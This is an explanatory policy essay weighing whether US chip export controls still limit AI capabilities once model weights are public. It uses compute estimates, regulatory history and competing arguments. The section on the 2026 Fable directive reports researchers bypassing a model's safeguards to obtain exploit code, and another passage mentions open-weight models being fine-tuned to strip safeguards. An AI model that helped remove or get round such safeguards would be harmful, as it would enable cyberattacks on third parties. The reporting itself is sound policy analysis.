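# Do compute controls still matter once capable AI model weights are public?

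## What chip controls restrict, and what publishing weights changes

Compute controls limit who may buy, rent or use the advanced chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are the export controls that the United States has applied since October 2022, mainly against China. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run a model, and analysts measure it either in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and hours. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes a huge cluster of specialized chips, so governments that want to influence who builds such models have restricted access to the chips.

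Some developers, however, publish their models' weights after training. Anyone can then download a model, run it, modify it, or use its outputs to train a smaller one, without repeating the enormous computation used to train the original. Chip controls can still limit further frontier training and very large-scale use. Whether they protect against anything else depends on how much compute it takes to run, modify, or train from a published model, and on what governments have actually restricted.

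### Training a model and using it

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, describes how developers build one. They first design the architecture, which is the arrangement of the operations. At that stage the outputs are largely meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, so that the outputs improve. The weights hold what the model has learned. The bureau considers them the part worth stealing because architectures and supporting code are often already public, or are easier to reverse engineer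 than new weights are to train.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word on average. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, which doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data, for instance to give it a specialty or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the usual procedure, in which a group of users sends a model a massive number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be done through an ordinary paid service, without the weights. The company running the service can at least close the users' accounts, but it can't cut off someone who has their own copy of the model.

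An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish such models from fully open-source ones, since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they don't need to. The developer also cannot take the model back. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely, and can fine-tune away the built-in safeguards at little cost. License terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise assumes that developers lose control at publication, although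 he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### When a control binds

A chip control restricts an activity only if the activity needs more compute than the actor can get without permission. The wording of the law doesn't determine either amount. Compute available without permission includes chips too weak for the rules to cover, chips the actor already owns and, in practice, rented or smuggled chips. This amount will differ greatly between an army and a small criminal group. A government may forbid the sale of a chip to someone without restricting what that person wants to do, if an ordinary gaming computer is enough for it.

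For the other quantity, what an activity needs, engineers use two rules of thumb:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Parameters here means the same thing as weights. Many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are the active parameters. The factor of 2 comes from the roughly one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter requires per token. Training uses the same forward calculation, then a backward one to work out how every weight should change. The backward calculation takes about twice as much compute as the forward one, which adds 4 to the original 2 and makes the factor for training 6.

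Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2025, makes a convenient example. It has about one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 operations. Now suppose that someone downloads the model and gives it a job of 10 million tokens, which is on the order of seventy or eighty full-length books. That comes to 2 × 32 billion × 10 million, or 6.4 × 10^17 operations, some 4.6 million times less than the training. (Moonshot kept the same trillion-parameter design with 32 billion active for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, according to a later version of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so a token costs about as much to process there.)

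The size of the model does not affect this ratio, because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The ratio equals three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in the job, so it shrinks as use grows. After about 46 trillion tokens of inference, the users of Kimi K2 will together have used as much compute as Moonshot did on the training run. One person's job uses far fewer tokens than that, but a company with many millions of customers can reach that total. Chip controls might therefore still limit large-scale use as well as frontier training.

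Both rules underestimate the compute needed. The training rule covers a single successful run, but developers also use compute on failed runs and on the small experiments that precede a big one. Many also now add a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that succeed, so each round requires a good deal of inference as well as training. The 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 do not include that stage. The inference rule counts only the work that the weights do. When a model has to consult a very long text, relating each new token to all the earlier ones takes additional compute. These corrections matter when an actor's compute supply is close to the limit, but for a single modest job they are far too small to close a several-million-fold gap. Neither rule covers whether the hardware has enough memory to hold the model, which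 for a model of this size is often the harder requirement to meet.

### US chip controls since 2022

The first US controls of this kind, in October 2022, required a license to export certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and much of the equipment for making chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said the aim was to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing their own advanced AI and weapons modeling. The bureau expected those services to use AI for faster and more accurate military decisions, autonomous systems, and surveillance of citizens. It also worried about calculations used to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

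A year later the bureau revised the technical limits and applied the controls to more countries. It also began to require a license for buyers anywhere in the world if they or their parent companies were headquartered in Macau or in a country on its arms-embargo list, which included China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

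The main limit for the most tightly controlled chips is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This figure is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Somewhat slower chips can also be controlled if they pack enough performance into a small area. A chip at the 4,800 limit can do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that peak speed, which real workloads never reach, one chip would need about 314 years to train Kimi K2. It would finish the operations for the 10-million-token job in 36 minutes, if it could hold the model in memory.

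The government appears to have meant to limit inference as well as training. The bureau has named inference at least once, describing the memory it restricted in December 2024 as "critical to AI training and inference at scale". The purposes it gave for the 2022 controls also suggest this, because an army that plans operations with AI, or a police force that tracks citizens with it, is running models and not only training them. The bureau said it controlled even small numbers of chips because military and intelligence services in the countries concerned could make use of them.

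By January 2025 the emphasis had moved almost entirely to the large clusters needed for frontier training. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. Countries that were neither allies nor under embargo could get limited quantities of chips without a license, well below what the most advanced models require, and larger quantities up to a national allocation. The bureau expected these countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A White House fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has the same emphasis. Its stated concern is that countries of concern might use chips sold abroad to train advanced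 systems, and it expressly leaves room for everyday applications "from telecommunications to banking". The bureau also wanted to give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop mitigations before the weights spread around the world.

So chip controls can be judged against at least two official aims. The 2022 aim is to keep useful hardware away from particular armies and intelligence services, and the 2025 aim is to limit who can obtain a frontier model at all. Publishing a strong model undermines the 2025 aim much more than the 2022 one.

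### How export law treats weights

US controls on AI have fallen mainly on hardware. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and confined to niche, closed-weight AI. The most ambitious attempt to go further was in the Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for model performance. Exporters would need a license for any destination unless an exception applied. Officials would presume denial for most of the world and approval for 18 listed allies and partners and the United States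 itself, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, also made it a warning sign if a cloud company was about to help certain foreign-headquartered customers train such a model.

The rule exempted published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this its general practice, and the White House promised that the rule "does not in any way inhibit" publication. The exemption fits an older principle in the bureau's Export Administration Regulations, which exclude software that is already widely available (section 734.7). An American company that wanted to send the closed weights of a covered model to a laboratory in Brazil would have needed a license and should have expected a refusal, but it could have posted the same weights on a public website without a license. The bureau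 had justified the control on closed weights by the danger that thieves could copy them and send them anywhere in the world at once. Publication also makes the weights available worldwide, though with the owner's consent.

ECCN 4E091 would not have covered Kimi K2 even if the model had been closed and American, because training it took only about one thirty-fourth of the threshold amount of compute.

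In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. Alongside the announcement, the department issued a policy statement on chips for training AI models, guidance on preventing diversion, and guidance on China's own advanced chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision of Congress's audit office, explains that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule. A year later it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, though unenforced, even though many lawyers have called it rescinded. In February 2026 the department sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, apparently to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule. It withdrew that text in March,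 as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) recorded. The strict controls on chips for China did not depend on the Diffusion Rule, because the bureau had left them unchanged when it wrote the rule.

### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

With ECCN 4E091 unenforced, the government used a different legal authority when it next acted against a model. On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees,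 according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. It is doubtful that there was any export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules (a separate rule addressed remote access to chips in November 2026). The Harvard Law Review essay finds the government's best reply weak. That reply is that distillation lets foreign laboratories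 extract a model's abilities through its answers, so access amounts to release. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reverse engineer source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. The essay adds that handing over the weights themselves probably would count.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the episode to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight successor to Kimi K2. Anthropic had an obvious interest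 in that finding, which concerns one set of fairly simple flaws, not everything Mythos 5 can do. Still, a letter to one company was enough to take Fable 5 away from every user within hours, which would be impossible with Kimi K2.7 because Moonshot cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded.

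## The view that public weights end the protection

Several writers conclude that chip controls stop protecting against a model once its weights are public, and a few would drop many of the controls altogether. Put in its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The compute that makes a model capable goes mainly into training it.
2. Publishing the weights gives everyone the result of that training.
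3. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and nobody can recall them.
4. Running or adapting a copy takes less compute than any practical chip control can keep from people.
5. So chip controls no longer limit who has the model's abilities.

Almost nobody disputes that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, agrees that it is. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, gives the example of GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech. People downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before it was taken down. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

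The claim about the remaining compute is less secure, because a percentage alone doesn't tell us whether a control binds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training, but that can still be a lot. One percent of Kimi K2's training would keep a single chip at the 4,800 limit busy for about three years at peak speed, or a hundred such chips for eleven or twelve days. One percent of a run at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations would be 10^24, a third of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Many fine-tuning jobs, however, are far smaller than these examples.

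*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises a similar reservation, that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the danger of deliberate misuse comes mostly from well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals, but less so about armies and intelligence services, which the United States was concerned about in 2022, because they usually have chips already.

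Defenders of the argument can reply that whatever the requirement is today, it will keep falling. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. He also cites an estimate that better prompting and similar techniques can improve an existing model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would, at under 1 percent of the cost. A public model could therefore become dangerous years after its release. Kembery prefers the term "high water mark" of capability to "frontier" because everything below the mark stays in circulation.

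As the requirement falls, a government could restrict weaker and weaker chips, but it would soon have to license the computers of universities, hospitals and gamers. This is why the argument refers to any *practical* control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that nobody can control a technology that gets a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. Kembery quotes the remark and finds it too deterministic, because people still decide whether to release dangerous models without safeguards.

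### Earlier versions, from 2024

In 2024 the argument was mostly a warning about releasing the weights of American models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that runs the chip controls. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its work on open-weight models, warned that public weights could "undercut the aims of U.S. chip controls". A rival country that used an American open-weight model would not need to buy the semiconductors to train a comparable one. Its companies could spend the savings on products, and its armed forces could run the model locally, where the American developer would not see how they used it.

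NTIA thought that publishing weights could also help rivals train their own models. It cited a comment from the Center for a New American Security, which said that leading Chinese laboratories had applied the architecture and training process of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and reached similar performance. NTIA said it did not know how much difference any of this made. It also noted that state-linked hackers had used ChatGPT, a closed service, when open models were available.

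NTIA was worried about American weights reaching countries under chip controls, but the best open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories, which are under those controls themselves. Meta could buy any chip it liked, so the controls did not affect whether it could train and release Llama, but Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, has to find enough chips to train a model before it can release one. Chip restrictions might therefore affect when such a model is released, even though they cannot control the copies afterwards.

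Critics of compute controls also often draw on Hooker (2024), *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, although she was criticizing a different policy, compute thresholds. These are legal rules that put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. The White House set a threshold of 10^26 operations in its 2023 executive order, and the European Union set one of 10^25 in its AI Act. Hooker called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

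Her main evidence was that small models were catching up with large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama easily beat Falcon, which had 180 billion. Developers made these gains partly through better data and distillation. They can also continue training a model that someone else has published, which makes it hard to say how many operations went into the result.

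Only part of this carries over to chip controls. The progress of small models supports the view that the remaining costs fall, but a developer who distills a stronger model may stay under a legal threshold and still need a cluster of chips that requires a license. Some of the other improvements Hooker lists use more compute when the model runs, such as writing out reasoning at length or producing many answers and keeping the best. These methods don't add to the count of training operations, so they are loopholes in a threshold based on that count, but they do need chips, and someone with few chips gets less out of them.

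Hooker proposed keeping thresholds but adjusting them automatically, so that they pick out perhaps the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year on an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Kembery expects small, concealed and open-weight models to weaken oversight designed around huge clusters, but he thinks that oversight will remain important for frontier models. He says the spread of small models makes regulating compute more important, because modest amounts of it begin to matter. He suggests, among other things, that online marketplaces for spare computing power should ask customers who use more than a certain amount to identify themselves.

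### A narrow claim and a broad one

The five steps support the narrow claim that chip controls do not keep the abilities of an already public model from anyone who has the hardware to run it. The broader claim that chip controls are now pointless does not follow from this.

After a model's release, chip controls could still delay the training of more capable models, including the next one that somebody publishes, and restrict how heavily anyone uses existing models. To call the controls pointless, one has to argue that the delay is negligible or not worth having. One also has to argue either that restricting heavy use prevents little harm, perhaps because a single copy on modest hardware is enough for the worst misuse, or that controls cannot restrict it. Someone who rejects these premises may still want to abolish the controls because they do more harm than good, but that requires evidence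 of the harm they do, not just evidence that weights are easy to copy.

### How far the 2026 critics go

Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) comes closest to arguing that public weights end the protection compute controls provide. A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, Stout urged policymakers to "abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims". He points out that weights can be copied endlessly at almost no cost and are already all over the world. He describes the chip restrictions as expensive speed bumps, because Chinese firms are switching to domestic chips and can make up for weaker ones with more electricity. Remote access weakens the controls further. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

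On the drawbacks of controls, Stout cites research by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen on a 2007 American export rule aimed at China. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term. The affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. This is evidence that controls can encourage substitutes, but also that they worked at first.

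Stout's point about copying is a much stronger argument against controls on weights than against controls on chips. He says that export controls are most likely to work on physical technology that governments can identify and isolate, which describes an advanced AI chip fairly well. He concedes that controls can buy time, and he still wants someone to monitor the physical infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) starts from the same premise about copying but reaches the opposite conclusion, that governance should move to the hardware. It compares weights to encryption, which spreads as software, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count.

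Kimi K3 itself gives some reason to doubt the broad claim. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says Moonshot built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable and used export-controlled Nvidia servers that it accessed through Thailand. If he is right, the controls had a serious gap, but Moonshot also went to some trouble to use the controlled hardware, which it probably wouldn't have done if other chips had worked just as well.

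In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" for controls on models. They write that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. They suspect that the controls sped this up by pushing China to build cheaper technology and give it away.

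Public weights may have ended the protection that compute controls gave. But Chinese laboratories might have narrowed the gap faster without the controls, and usage figures can't show whether they would have. If a shortage of chips forced those laboratories to economize, then the controls did constrain them, whatever the result.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that AI is starting to look "less like uranium and more like malware". The center thinks Washington overstates the long-term importance of compute controls. Like Stout, it would focus on the places where people use models, such as cloud services, identity checks and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. But no company stands between a downloaded model and its user to notice abuse, so if the ease of copying weights makes chip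 controls futile, it is at least as big a problem for the proposed replacement.

Stout and the center have a stronger case for spreading defensive AI. Stout argues that open models could provide phishing detection and other routine protection on billions of devices whose owners will never pay for a frontier subscription. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) had already made a related proposal to add defensive systems to existing policy. It argued that export controls can't keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy, easy to repurpose", but did not call for ending them.

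Two other critics do not hold the broad claim, though they sound as if they do. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes the American strategy of controlling chokepoints as increasingly one for "a world that no longer exists". Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. Yet the article says, "None of this makes export controls obsolete". It argues that they still impose costs and delays, especially in chipmaking equipment, but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. That claim is about leadership and market share, and a control could fail to keep America ahead while still keeping a dangerous capability away from someone for a year.

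Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, mainly because of smuggling through third countries, more efficient algorithms, and the growing importance of getting AI into wide use. The publication of weights plays only a small part in its argument. Chatham House accepts evidence that controls limit Chinese companies' compute and expects the controls to "remain a key tool". It would add restrictions on large training runs, the queries people can put to a model, and cloud access, because evading all of these at once is harder.

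The popularity of Chinese open-weight models also depends on hardware that the United States can regulate. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. This supports the narrow claim, since chips that the controls permit are helping more people use public models. But it also means that some of the heaviest use happens in large data centers, on chips whose sale Washington can restrict.

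## The view that chips still limit large-scale use

People who hold this view argue that chip controls still limit how much work anyone can get out of a public model. Downloading the model costs almost nothing, but every token it produces takes time on chips that the user has to own or rent. If the best results come from letting a model work on a problem for a long time, the weights alone are worth less.

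### Toby Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made the underlying argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). For years developers had improved their models mainly by using more compute in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In late 2024 employees at leading laboratories reported that the gains from this were shrinking. By then OpenAI had announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored higher on a difficult mathematics test when it used more compute on each problem.

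Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

- Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times as much inference on a task therefore helps about as much as five times as much pre-training (10^0.7 ≈ 5). A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. This rule is crude, because extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods reach a plateau where more compute stops helping. But that plateau can be far off. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

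A developer pays for pre-training once, and everyone who downloads the model benefits, but each user has to pay for inference on every task. Ord imagines that training compute stays flat while the inference used per task grows a hundredfold. In that scenario, someone who steals the weights or downloads an open-weight model avoids the training cost, but at any large scale that cost is smaller than the cost of inference. The hundredfold increase also means that a given cluster can work on only 1 percent as many tasks at once as it could with an equally capable model that got its ability from pre-training.

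### Inference that ends up in the weights

This argument covers only inference during deployment, when people use the finished model. Developers also run inference to train models, for example during reinforcement learning or to produce worked solutions for the next model to learn from. The developer pays for that inference, and the trained weights retain some of the resulting ability. If the developer then publishes the weights, users get the improvement without repeating the work, so this kind of inference makes public weights more valuable.

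Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Two copies of the model played each other, searching through possible continuations before each move by consulting the model thousands of times. DeepMind trained the model to predict the results of the search and repeated the cycle for 40 days. With search, the finished program had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Someone with the weights and very little computing power would have had a professional-strength player, because DeepMind had already done the searching during training. Superhuman play would have required more compute at every move.

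Ord expects developers of language models to use both kinds of inference. How much a chip shortage handicaps users of a public model depends on the mix, which outsiders usually can't see.

### The later, weaker version

In the February essay, Ord wrote that open-weight models could become "much less valuable" to their users and also less dangerous. Eight months later, Ord (2025) made the same case more cautiously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). There he wrote that the effect is to "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models.

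Ord does not explain the change, but a new passage on misuse probably accounts for some of it. A person who wants information for a chemical or biological weapon needs very good performance on only a few tasks and does not have to serve millions of customers, so they can run a lot of inference on each task. If extra inference can raise a weaker model to the necessary level, more of the models already in circulation become dangerous.

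In the October report, Ord also predicts that export controls will become less effective at limiting the spread of AI as inference grows in importance, which complicates citing him in favor of chip controls. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but companies can spread inference over many smaller data centers, so more suppliers can provide it. More compute per task makes chips more valuable but may also make them harder to police.

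### What more chips buy

Among users with the same weights, those with more chips can run more copies of the model, let each copy reason for longer, or have many copies try the same problem. Repeated attempts can turn an unreliable model into a fairly reliable one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time therefore has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. This works only if the user can recognize the right answer, and it works less well if the model keeps making the same mistake. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

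Serving many people takes even more. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is more than the 46 trillion or so at which the users of Kimi K2 would match the compute of its training run. (The comparison is generous, because the 60 trillion include input that systems had already processed and could partly reuse.)

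More chips also allow a laboratory to hand more of its research to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The estimate does not cover public models, but a laboratory using one would still need chips for its agents as well as its experiments.

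### How many agents a cluster can run

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a test that measures how many AI agents a given set of hardware can run at once. The company replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. The sessions last up to 200 turns, and the average request contains about 27,000 input tokens. The company adds simultaneous sessions until the hardware can no longer keep up a set speed, and it counts each session as one agent.

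The model in the first tests was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. At a target speed of 30 tokens a second, each of NVIDIA's GB300 chips supported 57.5 agents and each of its older H200 chips supported 1.4, according to NVIDIA. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the capacity of a small server, a single large rack and a big data center, if we assume that the racks in the data center work independently:

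| Hardware | Agents at once | Time to produce 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 chips (one server) | 11 | about 950 years |
| 72 GB300 chips (one rack) | 4,140 | about 2.6 years |
| 100,000 GB300 chips | 5.75 million | about 16 hours |

The 10 trillion tokens in the last column represent a million hard questions at 10 million tokens each. Each question gets 10,000 times the 1,000 tokens that Ord takes as the typical length of an answer. The small server could produce 10 million tokens for one question in about eight hours by running separate attempts in parallel. Chip controls could therefore greatly limit how many problems someone attacks this way, but could do very little to stop someone with one good server from attacking a single problem. Even eleven agents can do a meaningful amount of work, since they can work around the clock and cover the equivalent of 33 eight-hour shifts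 a day.

The difference between the two chips is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and thinks it may have more room for improvement. The result for the rack does look about right. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 6 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 on requests with 25,000 tokens of input. That is about 3,600 simultaneous users per rack, each getting 35 tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, the number of users falls to about 300 per rack, so very long texts need far more hardware per user.

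Large operators also run models more efficiently. To produce each new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. In Epoch AI's basic calculation for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, a GB200 rack's total output keeps rising until it has about 870 simultaneous users. Someone running a handful of jobs gets far fewer tokens from each reading of the weights.

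In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold over a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) expect the hardware produced over the next two years to be able to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

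This growth has two opposing effects on chip controls. A country that can't buy the newest chips may fall behind faster in running agents than its arithmetic capacity alone would suggest. NVIDIA reports that, for the same electricity, GB300 racks process up to 15 times as much as H200 servers when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with the larger Kimi K3. These are a seller's best cases, but they suggest that access to new chips matters more as public models get bigger. On the other hand, if capacity grew 4.6-fold a year for three years, someone who kept the same tiny share of the world's total could run almost a hundred times as many agents. Controls may therefore preserve a gap between countries without keeping anyone below a fixed level of use.

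### Moonshot's shortage

Moonshot ran short of chips in July 2026, days after unveiling Kimi K3. On July 19, it announced that demand over 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as writing "Our GPUs are feeling it," a reference to its AI chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions and planned to reopen them in batches as it added capacity. The halt applied to consumer subscriptions, and Moonshot reserved its available compute for existing subscribers, according to TechNode (2026). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

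Shen links the episode to American export controls, which have left Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). But a popular launch can also overwhelm a company that faces no export controls. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The controls probably made Moonshot's shortage worse, though the halt alone can't show by how much.

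For the argument about public weights, it matters more that Moonshot closed its subscriptions before releasing K3's weights, which it planned to do by July 27. Until the release, people who wanted the model could get it only from Moonshot. The halt is therefore good evidence that a lack of chips can limit the use of a model that only its developer can run, but weak evidence about a model that anyone can host.

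A more relevant shortage came earlier, after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with public weights. Moonshot's capacity to serve other companies' software quickly became tight, and some business customers offered commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to secure priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). These customers could in principle have run K2.5 elsewhere, so their offers suggest that outside hosts were an imperfect substitute, at least for a while. They may have valued Moonshot's support or prices, or wanted to avoid the trouble of moving.

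### Other companies' chips

Nevertheless, publishing a model's weights lets a developer with few chips reach users through companies that have many. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, says that releasing the weights allows a company like Moonshot to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Chan thinks limited access to chips is one reason, though not the only one, that Chinese laboratories like this strategy. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly suspect that the controls have pushed Chinese developers to give their models away.

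Three hosting companies, Baseten, DeepInfra and Together AI, already serve DeepSeek V4 Pro on recent American chips, according to NVIDIA. Epoch AI has pointed out that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, so there is plenty of hardware these companies could use. A software company in Ohio that wants a thousand agents running a Chinese model can pay a host, regardless of how many chips the Chinese developer has. The price may rise if demand keeps growing faster than supply, but that would affect everyone who rents chips. Export controls add a restriction only for customers who can't access those chips or can't let someone else run the model for them.

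Armies and intelligence services need chips under their own control for secure work on a large scale, even if the model is free. An army that used a foreign host to analyze intercepted messages or plan an operation would be sending its secrets to a foreign company's computers, and the host could cut it off at any moment. The United States has a large advantage in computing power. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

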